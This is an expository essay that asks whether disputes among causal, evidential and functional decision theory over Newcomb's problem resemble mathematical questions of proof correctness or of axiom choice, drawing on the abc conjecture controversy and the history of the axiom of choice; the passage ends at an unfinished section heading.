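# Mathematical proof, the choice of axioms and whether decision theory can be settled

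## The dispute in decision theory and the two kinds of mathematical question

A decision theory is a rule for picking the rational option, given what an agent believes and values. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have worked on such rules for about a century. Most agree that an agent should weight the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. There are three rival theories about those cases, and no argument has led their defenders to agree.

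Mathematicians agree almost completely on which proofs are correct, but much less on which axioms to start from or even which logic to use. The dispute in decision theory might be like the question of whether a proof is correct, which careful people settle, or like the choice of axioms or logic, which they may never settle.

### Three theories and Newcomb's problem

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the option that has the highest expected value when they treat the choice itself as evidence about the world. The two rules usually recommend the same option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study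 for an exam. Studying raises the chance of passing and is also evidence that the student will pass, so both rules favour it. The rules can disagree when an act is evidence of a good outcome that it does not help cause.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made the split famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, and the contents can no longer change by the time she chooses.

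| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent asks what she should expect on learning that she had made each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A CDT agent, by contrast, reasons that the forecast has already been made, so her choice cannot change the probability *p* that the million is in the opaque box. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she takes both. Since the predictor very likely foresaw this, she most likely gets only $1,000.

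The two theories conflict even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If its accuracy is *R*, taking one box has the higher expected value under EDT whenever *R* is above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin flip.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at length in a 2017 paper, and Levinstein and Soares presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, a fixed function that takes beliefs and aims and returns an act. She picks the best output, given that everything that depends on the procedure changes with its output. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor and an agent are related in much the same way,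 because the forecast comes from an accurate model of how she decides. The million is there with probability 0.99 if her procedure returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "two boxes". The calculation is the same as for EDT, so she takes only one box and leaves the $1,000.

Despite this similarity, FDT and EDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. She refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both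 smoke. The FDT agent does so because the lesion contains no model of her decision-making and would be there whatever her decision procedure output.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. A two-boxer can work out the $990,000 but denies that it is the figure to act on. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

### Axioms, models and what they leave open

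An axiom is a statement that mathematicians assume within a system rather than derive. A proof is a series of steps from the axioms to a conclusion, each following rules of logic, so anyone who accepts the axioms and the rules must accept the conclusion.

The axioms for a group make a small example. A group is a collection of things together with an operation, written ∘, that combines any two of them into a member of the same collection. There are three axioms:

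- Grouping makes no difference: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c).
- Some member e changes nothing: e ∘ a = a ∘ e = a, for every a.
- Every a has a partner b that undoes it: a ∘ b = b ∘ a = e.

A group cannot have two different members that change nothing when combined with any member. Suppose that e and f are both such members. Then e ∘ f = f, because e changes nothing, and e ∘ f = e, because f changes nothing. So e and f are the same. This proof is complete, and nobody who has followed it still disagrees.

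The axioms do not settle whether a ∘ b always equals b ∘ a, a property mathematicians call commutativity. A model is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and two models show this. One is the whole numbers (positive, negative and zero) with addition, where order never matters, so 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. The other is the rearrangements of three cards in a row, with ∘ meaning "do one, then the other". If the row starts as ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

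Anything that follows from the axioms holds in every model of them. Commutativity holds for the numbers but fails for the cards, so it can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Such a statement is called logically independent of them. The models also show that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, because a contradiction cannot hold in any structure.

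Someone could add commutativity to the three group axioms as a fourth, or add its denial. Both larger systems are consistent, and the original three axioms prove neither addition. This is uncontroversial for groups, and mathematicians study both kinds, abelian and non-abelian. Adding axioms to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is more contentious, because nearly all of mathematics can be built on ZFC and many mathematicians want to know which further axioms are *true*, not just which are interesting.

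### The axioms behind expected utility

Decision theory has axioms and theorems of its own. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then there are numbers on which she counts as maximizing expected utility, whether or not she has ever done such a sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known one in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known chances over a list of prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the four axioms, which in plain words are these:

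- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportions, with any third lottery C.

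(The independence axiom has nothing to do with logical independence. The clash of names is bad luck.)

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75.

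This theorem is as secure as the one about groups, but it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because it assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are given. The dispute there is about which probabilities to assign to the outcomes of taking one box.

Later theorems come closer. The philosopher James Joyce proved a very general one in 1999. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one reads the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs an act. The result is EDT if this is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the news of the act. The result is CDT if it is the probability after an intervention that sets the act and changes only what the act causes. In Joyce's words, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, rival decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be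 evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares add another reading, in which the intervention sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, and they believe Joyce's theorem covers FDT as well.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, doubts it. The outputs of a fixed mathematical function could not have been different, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output is supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if she does this while staying certain of elementary arithmetic, her probabilities are probably incoherent, and Joyce's theorem requires coherent ones. FDT's founders themselves say that how to reason from such a supposition is an open problem. The choice between CDT and EDT, at least, looks much like the case of groups and commutativity. The shared axioms fit both theories, so nobody can use those axioms alone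 to decide between them.

### Three answers

Some mathematical questions are about what follows from given axioms, and others are about which axioms to adopt. Decision theorists could be arguing over either kind of question, or over something with no good parallel in mathematics.

Suppose first that the dispute is about what follows. Then one side has made a mistake or missed a consequence of what it already accepts, and a good enough argument would show this. Neal writes as if this were so, and argues that the debate has dragged on because people conduct it in the abstract, where common sense is little help. Neal describes predictors that could work with today's technology by using statistical patterns among the participants, and hopes that everyone will then see that taking both boxes is right. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It criticizes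 theorists for naming a best theory for Newcomb's problem without giving an objective measure of performance, and proposes measuring a decision rule by the expected utility it yields under a stated causal model. Given that measure and a model, decision rules can be ranked by calculation.

Fifty-seven years of stalemate is not a strong objection to this answer, since Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than three centuries. But mathematicians knew throughout what a proof of it would have to be like. One-boxers and two-boxers have no such understanding of what would settle their dispute, and they will argue about any list of candidate measures they are given.

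That difficulty is the main reason to think that the question is closer to the adoption of axioms. On this view both sides reason well from different starting points, and they disagree over a foundational choice, meaning a choice among axioms, logics or decision theories that no shared premises decide. The argument from dominance is a good test of this view. Two-boxers appeal to the principle that one should never take an option that does worse however the world happens to be, which sounds like something everybody could accept. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "however the world happens to be" depends on an unstated decision about what to hold fixed. Taking both boxes is better if one holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, but if one instead holds fixed the tie between the agent's procedure and the forecast, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Each theory has its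 own notion of dominance, so the principle can't settle the dispute between them.

Schwarz, who finds some of FDT's recommendations insane, makes a similar point. If someone could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, Schwarz would pay and an FDT agent would refuse, but Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (Horwich 1985) argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT either. This counts against Neal's strategy, because the two theories agree in most familiar decisions, and a case that both get right doesn't favor either. None of this rules out a shared premise that nobody has thought of yet.

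The dispute may also be like neither kind of question. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay from the online rationalist community, compares it to a debate over the best programming language. The answer to "Which theory is better for the agent?" depends on what one imagines changing. If a miracle overrode the agent's nature at the moment of choice, after the forecast was made, she would do best to take both boxes. But if one compares people who in fact take one box with people who in fact take two, the one-boxers are richer. The essay lists eight such readings and argues that nothing remains to debate once someone picks a sufficiently precise one. If so, there is no hidden theorem to find or true axiom to recognize, and decision theories are tools that suit some jobs better than others.

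One reader of the essay replied with an analogy to chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had their own way of thinking about materials before anyone knew of elements and molecules. Each way was useful somewhere, and it would have been natural but wrong to conclude that none was best. Unlike the commutative law, decision theories have consequences for the people who act on them, and defenders of FDT hold that its followers earn more than followers of rival theories. If such evidence could settle the dispute, decision theory would have more in common with engineering than with mathematics.

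### Leaving the question to later reflection

Some people would rather leave the question to more capable minds. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), argues in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that nobody has to settle now what the expected value of an action really means. One can define an action's value as how good one would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and then build an AI that picks the action with the highest value on its best estimate. Decision theory becomes part of what that process covers, and in the meantime the AI acts sensibly given its uncertainty. Christiano grants that the AI will still need some way to reason about the consequences of its actions, and that understanding decision theory might help people see how goal-directed behaviour arises inside such a system, but thinks this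 is a weaker case for studying the subject today than people often assume.

The risk of delegating the question depends on what kind of question it is. If the right decision theory follows from things everyone already accepts, it hardly matters who does the reflecting, as long as they do it well. Wei Dai, whose 2009 work anticipated parts of FDT, includes a possibility of this sort in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, in which there are facts about which decision theory to use and the species that build the largest civilizations tend to discover them. The last possibility on Dai's list is that there are no facts about rationality at all, for instance because no theory does best in every situation and nobody can agree on how to judge which is best overall.

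If the choice is more like adopting an axiom, the result of reflection may depend on its starting point, which for an AI system is partly a matter of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how this can happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The experimenters had Kimi, a Chinese language model, play the game against its own twin, and rewarded each attempt by how far it scored above or below the average of a group of attempts. This made EDT reasoning that led to cooperation less likely and CDT reasoning that led to defection more likely. The rewards made Kimi more favourable to CDT without anyone giving it a new argument about Newcomb's problem. If a developer then asked such a model to reflect on decision theory, its answer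 would come partly from that training.

If a decision theory is a tool, an AI can choose one well only for a particular purpose, so the people who delegate the choice have to state that purpose first.

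## How mathematicians come to agree on proofs

Published proofs rarely go all the way back to the axioms. Authors leave out steps they think a trained reader can supply, because a proof that included every step would be too long to follow. Readers have to judge whether the missing steps can be filled in, and they sometimes disagree.

### From claim to acceptance

One example is Euclid's theorem, which states that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). Suppose a student offers this proof: take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The result is a new prime, so no finite list can contain every prime.

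A reader challenges the claim that the result is prime by pointing out that multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. The student must now repair the step or withdraw the proof, and here a repair is easy. The proof only requires that some prime divides the result. That prime cannot be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The reader may still ask why any prime has to divide the result, and the student can answer this last objection in smaller steps. The smallest divisor of the result greater than 1 must be prime. If it were not, some smaller number above 1 would divide it and therefore also divide the result, so it would not be the smallest.

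In *Mathematical consensus*, Wagner (2022) calls this kind of exchange a negotiation. It usually ends in agreement that the theorem now has a valid proof, but the participants may still disagree about whether the repaired proof is effectively the same as the original. Their answer determines whether they think the student had a proof all along and explained it badly, or had no proof in the first version.

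Professional mathematicians go through much the same process when they submit a paper to a journal. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and on about 100 referees' reports. Referees look for the few places where the real difficulty must lie, and seldom read a paper line by line. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 for that reason. They also slow down when a result looks too strong, or when a technique looks too weak to prove it. Most papers get only one referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the work, though one mathematician recalled doing nothing else for six weeks.

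Referees rarely find an error that destroys a result. Much more often they find a gap, which one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described as "a spot where a miracle happens". The referee can follow everything before and after the gap, but cannot see how the author got from one to the other. This may be the author's fault or the referee's. One referee admitted in a second report that they no longer knew why they had objected to a step in the first report.

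When someone finds a gap in a proof, the author usually fills it. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and one of the referees, Nick Katz, kept emailing him questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the same material. Wiles repaired the proof with a former student, Richard Taylor, and published it in 1995. Anthropic's model Claude has since produced a version that a computer can check (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

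Other authors withdraw their proofs when a mistake is found. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in a paper of his own that a leading journal had already accepted, and withdrew it at the last stage before printing. The result was true, and someone else proved it two years later. The mathematician Edward Nelson readily gave up a much more dramatic claim, that he had proved Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to be inconsistent. Cognition and Culture's *Why do mathematicians always agree?* recounts that Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk pointed to a specific mistake, and Nelson agreed that the proof had failed.

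The same pattern appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model about 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a sign error was the cause. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier.

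Mathematicians keep checking proofs after a journal accepts them. Greiffenhagen's editors acknowledge that published papers contain mistakes, and expect other mathematicians to find the important ones when they try to use the results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, pays only if two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

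### How far the agreement reaches

Experiments on how mathematicians judge proofs have had mixed results. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019) describes an experiment in which Weber and Czocher showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and asked whether each was a valid proof. Two were typical textbook proofs, one was purely visual, one relied on a computer, and one offered only empirical evidence. More than 98% of the mathematicians accepted the textbook proofs, and all of them rejected the empirical argument. But 62% accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted the visual one. The participants regarded these two as unusual and knew that many of their colleagues might judge them differently.

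Mathematicians' disagreements about proofs may not be limited to strange cases. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

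Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. That seems right, but the participants were judging a fixed text and could not ask its author for more detail on the doubtful step, as a referee would. The experiment shows how far apart mathematicians can be before any negotiation, but is less informative about where they would end up afterwards. Still, the participants who had accepted the argument were stubborn, which suggests that an objection may not always persuade people as quickly as it persuaded Nelson.

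Mathematicians seem to share an idea of what a proof should be. Davies and colleagues asked 45 mathematicians and 130 students to explain in 40 words or fewer what mathematicians mean by proof, then showed the answers in pairs to 29 mathematicians, who picked the better one in each pair. When the researchers split these judges randomly into two groups, the groups' rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16.

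*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argues that mathematicians' ability to agree does not differ in kind from that of other scientists. It points out that physicists also seem to agree perfectly about the laws of optics, at least in everyday conditions.

Mathematicians have not always agreed as well as they do now. Newton and Leibniz founded calculus on infinitely small quantities, which by modern standards made little sense, and mathematicians did not arrive at the present definitions until the nineteenth century. Wagner argues that agreement about validity was much weaker in earlier European mathematics, or that people understood it differently, and that it rose sharply around 1900. Logicians were then learning to write mathematics in formal languages, with every rule explicit, but their work is hard to credit for the rise because, as Wagner says, mathematicians hardly ever write their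 proofs in these languages.

Formal proof could still matter as a standard in the background. Clarke-Doane's *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics* discusses what the mathematician Michael Harris calls the "central dogma" of mathematical formalism, the principle that an ordinary proof is valid if and only if it indicates that a formal one exists. On this view, the student who defended Euclid's theorem never had to write a formal proof, but only to keep moving towards one until the reader was satisfied. As Clarke-Doane acknowledges, nobody has a precise account of what "indicates" means here, but the principle does explain why it is reasonable to ask for smaller steps, and why both sides expect to reach steps that can't be broken down further.

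### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians occasionally fail to agree on whether a proof is correct. The best-known case began in August 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture that was more than 500 pages long.

The conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and their sum *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is bigger than *c*. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so *d* is 78. But for 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30. According to the conjecture, *c* is rarely much bigger than *d*: for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have *c* > *d*^(1+ε).

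Mochizuki's argument depended on a large body of new definitions and notation that almost no other mathematicians could follow. Three months after it appeared, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, objected that an argument is not a proof until it convinces other mathematicians, and that whoever claims the proof is responsible for convincing them. Years later, the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix translated large parts of the argument into more familiar terms and reported a gap that one of them called "serious" and "unfixable". Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand the work. A peer-reviewed journal published the papers in 2021, but Mochizuki was its chief editor, and publication changed little. According to Greiffenhagen, some mathematicians believe the proof, others think it is flawed, and many suspend judgement.

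When someone objects to a proof, the author is supposed to answer in smaller steps that the objector can check. This did not work here because the two sides could not agree on what the steps were. Scholze and Stix criticized a simplified version of the argument, and Mochizuki denied that the simplification was faithful. Wagner's question of whether two versions are the same proof normally affects who gets credit, but here it determines whether the objection applies to Mochizuki's proof.

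People disagree about who is to blame. The number theorist Andrew Granville, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, says that anyone with a difficult new idea has a duty to explain it as accessibly as possible, and that Mochizuki chose not to. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, treats the objections as mathematical misunderstandings. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, finding that a theorem Mochizuki relied on cannot supply the many distinct structures the argument needs, and offering a broader theory that is supposed to include Mochizuki's as a special case.

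Mochizuki has now turned to computer checking. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) writes that mathematicians will not study the IUT papers seriously until they have some confidence in them, which they cannot get without studying them. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, is meant to break this circle by recording the logic in a form nobody can misread. The plan has five stages, beginning with the step that has attracted the most public attention. In April 2026 the team was still early in the first stage, and its code was not ready for release.

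The argument over Mochizuki's proof has lasted fourteen years, but it is about whether a conclusion follows, so a complete derivation that other people could check would end it. Mochizuki's project would make little sense if such a derivation couldn't settle the question.

### What mathematicians agree about

When two mathematicians accept Euclid's proof, it isn't obvious what they have agreed to. Clarke-Doane distinguishes three possibilities:

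1. There are infinitely many primes.
2. It follows from the Peano axioms that there are infinitely many primes.
3. It follows *in classical logic* from the Peano axioms that there are infinitely many primes.

Classical logic is the logic that most mathematicians use, in which every statement is either true or false. Some mathematicians reject it.

When mathematicians agree on a proof, the safest interpretation is that they agree the theorem follows from the axioms in classical logic. People who reject classical logic can accept this too, just as someone who thinks a law is unjust can agree about what it forbids. Clarke-Doane thinks it would be bold to say that mathematicians agree on the theorem itself, since this seems to credit them with knowing something about how many things exist that physicists don't know. It is more charitable to say they agree that the theorem follows from the axioms,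 but not naming a logic suggests that they also agree on which logic is correct, and most mathematicians have probably never taken a position on that.

Even here there is a catch. Checking what follows in a logic takes reasoning, and the reasoning has to use some logic of its own. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Graham Priest, a philosopher who holds that some contradictions are true. Priest describes a system of arithmetic that contains contradictions, with a logic that stops them from making every statement provable. Within the system there is a sentence G that amounts to "G is not provable in this system". Yet the system has a proof of G. Now let two people check whether G is provable:

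- One reasons classically, inspects the proof and concludes that G is provable. She rejects the claim that G is not provable.
- The other reasons within Priest's own system. She also concludes that G is provable. But she has proved G, and G amounts to the claim that it is not provable, so she accepts that as well.

They are looking at the same system and the same proof but disagree about whether "G is not provable" correctly describes it. Ultrafinitists, who doubt that extremely large numbers exist, could cause a similar problem by denying that some finite string of symbols is a proof.

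Hardly anyone disagrees in these ways, and Clarke-Doane doesn't suggest otherwise. Proof alone cannot explain this agreement, because a proof settles a matter only between people who already agree on how to check it. If Wagner is right that today's consensus is barely more than a century old, changes in how mathematicians work must be at least part of the explanation.

### What decision theorists agree about

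Clarke-Doane's distinction is useful for Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should take both boxes, but they agree that CDT tells the agent to do so. Each side can do the other's calculation and get the same answer. Even Schwarz, who rejects FDT, has to agree with its defenders about what it recommends in order to criticize it. The representation theorems, including Joyce's, are equally uncontroversial as mathematics.

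People do sometimes disagree about what a decision theory recommends. Some defenders of EDT, notably the philosopher Ellery Eells, deny that it tells the agent in the smoking lesion problem not to smoke. If the lesion works by giving her a craving, and she has already noticed the craving, then her choice may give her no further evidence about the lesion, and EDT lets her smoke. This disagreement is mostly about how to fill in the story. Once both sides agree on the probability of a lesion given each choice and everything the agent knows, they get the same answer. FDT is less settled. Until its founders solve their open problem about supposing a different output, people can reasonably disagree about what FDT recommends in some cases. This is an ordinary mathematical gap, and they may be able to fill it.

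Adding smaller steps helped with Euclid's proof because they ended in things the reader already believed, but it doesn't settle the main dispute about which boxes to take. In the dominance argument for taking both boxes, a one-boxer challenges the principle that the agent should hold fixed whatever her choice does not cause. A two-boxer can say more about why only causal effects should count, but each smaller step will either fail to establish the principle or contain another one that the one-boxer rejects for the same reason. An argument for one box has the same problem at the step from "one-boxers can expect $990,000" to "she should take one box", where the smaller steps also end in the point at issue.

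Decision theorists agree about what follows from a given theory roughly as well as mathematicians agree about what follows from given axioms, so none of this makes them worse at reasoning. Mathematicians also find it harder to agree on which axioms to accept. *Intuition and Observation* examines the idea that intuitions support axioms as observations support scientific laws, and finds a decisive difference in that scientists almost all agree on the observations, while mathematicians conspicuously disagree about the intuitions. Decision theorists disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem. Many two-boxers treat the pull of the extra $1,000 as evidence for CDT, while one-boxers regard it as a mistake that a good theory should correct.

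## How the axiom of choice came to be accepted

Mathematicians have sometimes agreed on an axiom after a bitter quarrel. When Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904, most of those who wrote about it were critical. By the end of the 1930s, students were routinely learning it. Nobody had derived it from the other axioms, and mathematicians later proved that this was impossible. If decision theorists could come to accept a principle in the same way, they might be able to end their dispute without a shared premise.

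### Choosing infinitely many times

The axiom of choice (AC) is the statement that every collection of non-empty sets has a choice function, which picks one member from each set. For the sets {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, one choice function picks 0, 1 and 0, and the other picks 0, 1 and 1. This example doesn't require AC, because the other axioms of set theory are enough to prove that every finite collection of non-empty sets has a choice function.

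Nobody can finish writing down picks from an infinite collection of sets, so one would like a rule for making them. Sometimes there is an obvious rule, such as "take the smaller" for infinitely many pairs of different real numbers. The Alignment Forum's *axiom of choice* quotes Bertrand Russell's illustration that one needs the axiom for infinitely many pairs of socks but not for infinitely many pairs of shoes. "Take the left shoe" is a rule, but nothing distinguishes one sock from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives a mathematical version of the socks, in which the members of each pair are arbitrary sets of real numbers. AC guarantees that a choice function exists for these pairs but does not specify one.

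### Zermelo and his critics

Zermelo wanted the axiom in order to prove a claim by Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory. Cantor held that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be put in an order in which every non-empty part of the set has a first member. Ordering by size does this for the whole numbers from 1 upwards but not for the positive real numbers, which have no smallest member, so Cantor's claim implies that they can be well-ordered in some other way. According to *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025), Cantor first treated the claim as a law of thought that needed no proof, and looked for a proof when others did not accept it.

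Zermelo's proof took three pages. It begins by assigning to every non-empty subset of a set M one "distinguished" member. The distinguished member of M comes first in the new order, and the distinguished member of what remains after removing it comes second. The process continues, past infinitely many steps if necessary, until nothing remains. AC guarantees that such an assignment exists, and the rest of the proof is uncontroversial by comparison. In *100 years of Zermelo’s axiom of choice*, Martin-Löf (2006) calls the reaction presumably the liveliest discussion mathematicians have ever had about whether to accept an axiom. Writers from Germany, France, England, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands took part.

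Émile Borel had objected that Zermelo's proof was no better than numbering the members of a set one by one and continuing past infinity. Jacques Hadamard disagreed in *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (1905), an exchange of letters among four French mathematicians. He argued that Zermelo's choices are independent of each other, whereas in numbering the members one by one, each choice depends on the earlier ones. Hadamard granted that Zermelo had given no way to carry out his choices and that perhaps nobody ever would. But he considered whether an assignment of choices exists to be a completely different question from whether anyone can describe it.

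René Baire went further than Borel. He wrote that having an infinite set is nothing like having a bag of marbles that one person can hand to another. In his view, someone who is given a set has not been given all its subsets, so imagining a choice from every one of them made no sense, though he admitted that the idea contained no contradiction.

Henri Lebesgue asked whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He called this a matter of convention, but thought that mathematicians could build solidly only if they answered no. This position was awkward, as he half admitted, because in his doctoral thesis he had proved that sets of a certain kind exist while doubting that anyone could ever name one.

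Hadamard answered yes to Lebesgue's question. He wrote that there were two conceptions of mathematics and that nothing in the letters gave a reason to switch from one to the other. One-boxers and two-boxers could say much the same about their own disagreement. But Hadamard also argued that mathematics had advanced by taking in things that earlier mathematicians excluded because they could not describe them. He gave the example of Riemann's opponents, who had refused to recognize a function unless someone could write a formula for it.

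Zermelo answered the critics in 1908 with two papers. One restated the axiom without mentioning choosing. In this version, for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each. Zermelo pointed out that Cantor, Richard Dedekind and others had long used the principle without stating it, and took this as a sign that it was self-evident. Since self-evidence is partly subjective, Zermelo added a list of theorems that seemed unprovable without the axiom, and invited readers to judge whether mathematics could do without them. The other paper gave the first explicit axioms for set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* lists all seven, including AC.

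Four things then changed people's minds, to different degrees: the discovery that critics had used the axiom themselves, the practice of marking where a proof depends on it, the results it made possible, and a proof that it adds no contradiction.

### Tacit use and marked use

Hadamard had already told Borel that one of Borel's own arguments used correspondences that Borel could not describe. A more common example is the theorem that countably many countable sets together make a countable set. A set is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. In the usual proof, each set is listed in its own row of a table, and the table is then read diagonally to give a single list. But each infinite set can be listed in infinitely many ways, and the proof requires choosing one list for every set at once. Analysts used the theorem for years without noticing this. Lebesgue's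 theory of measure, which extends length and volume to complicated sets, depends on choices of the same kind.

One critic, Charles de la Vallée Poussin, tried to be consistent. According to *history of AC*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, he would state this theorem in the second edition of a book on Lebesgue's integral only with the condition that someone must give the lists explicitly.

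The critics were embarrassed to have used choice tacitly, but they had mostly relied on the axiom of dependent choice (DC), which is much weaker than AC. DC permits an infinite sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the one before, while AC permits any number of choices at once, even uncountably many. Zame (2007) observes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that DC is enough for all of classical analysis and almost all of formal economics. Borel and Lebesgue could therefore have accepted DC and kept their own theorems while still rejecting AC.

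As Therrien explains in *The Axiom of Choice and the Road Paved by Sierpiński*, from 1916 the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński asked which theorems needed AC, what followed from it and how its various forms were related, and paid little attention to whether it was legitimate. A mathematician who doubted AC could read each of his results as "if AC holds, then …" and agree with it, though not all doubters wanted to. The mathematician Eric Schechter repeats a story about Alfred Tarski, who proved that AC is equivalent to a statement about the sizes of infinite sets and submitted the proof to a Paris journal. In the story, Maurice Fréchet and Lebesgue both rejected it without finding fault with the proof. Fréchet's reason was that an implication between two well-known truths was nothing new, and Lebesgue's was that an implication between two false statements was of no interest.

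By 1941 Lebesgue was writing of a revolution and said that "things are no longer in the same place". He acknowledged that mathematicians had used the axiom fruitfully since the work of Sierpiński and the Polish school.

### Welcome and unwelcome results

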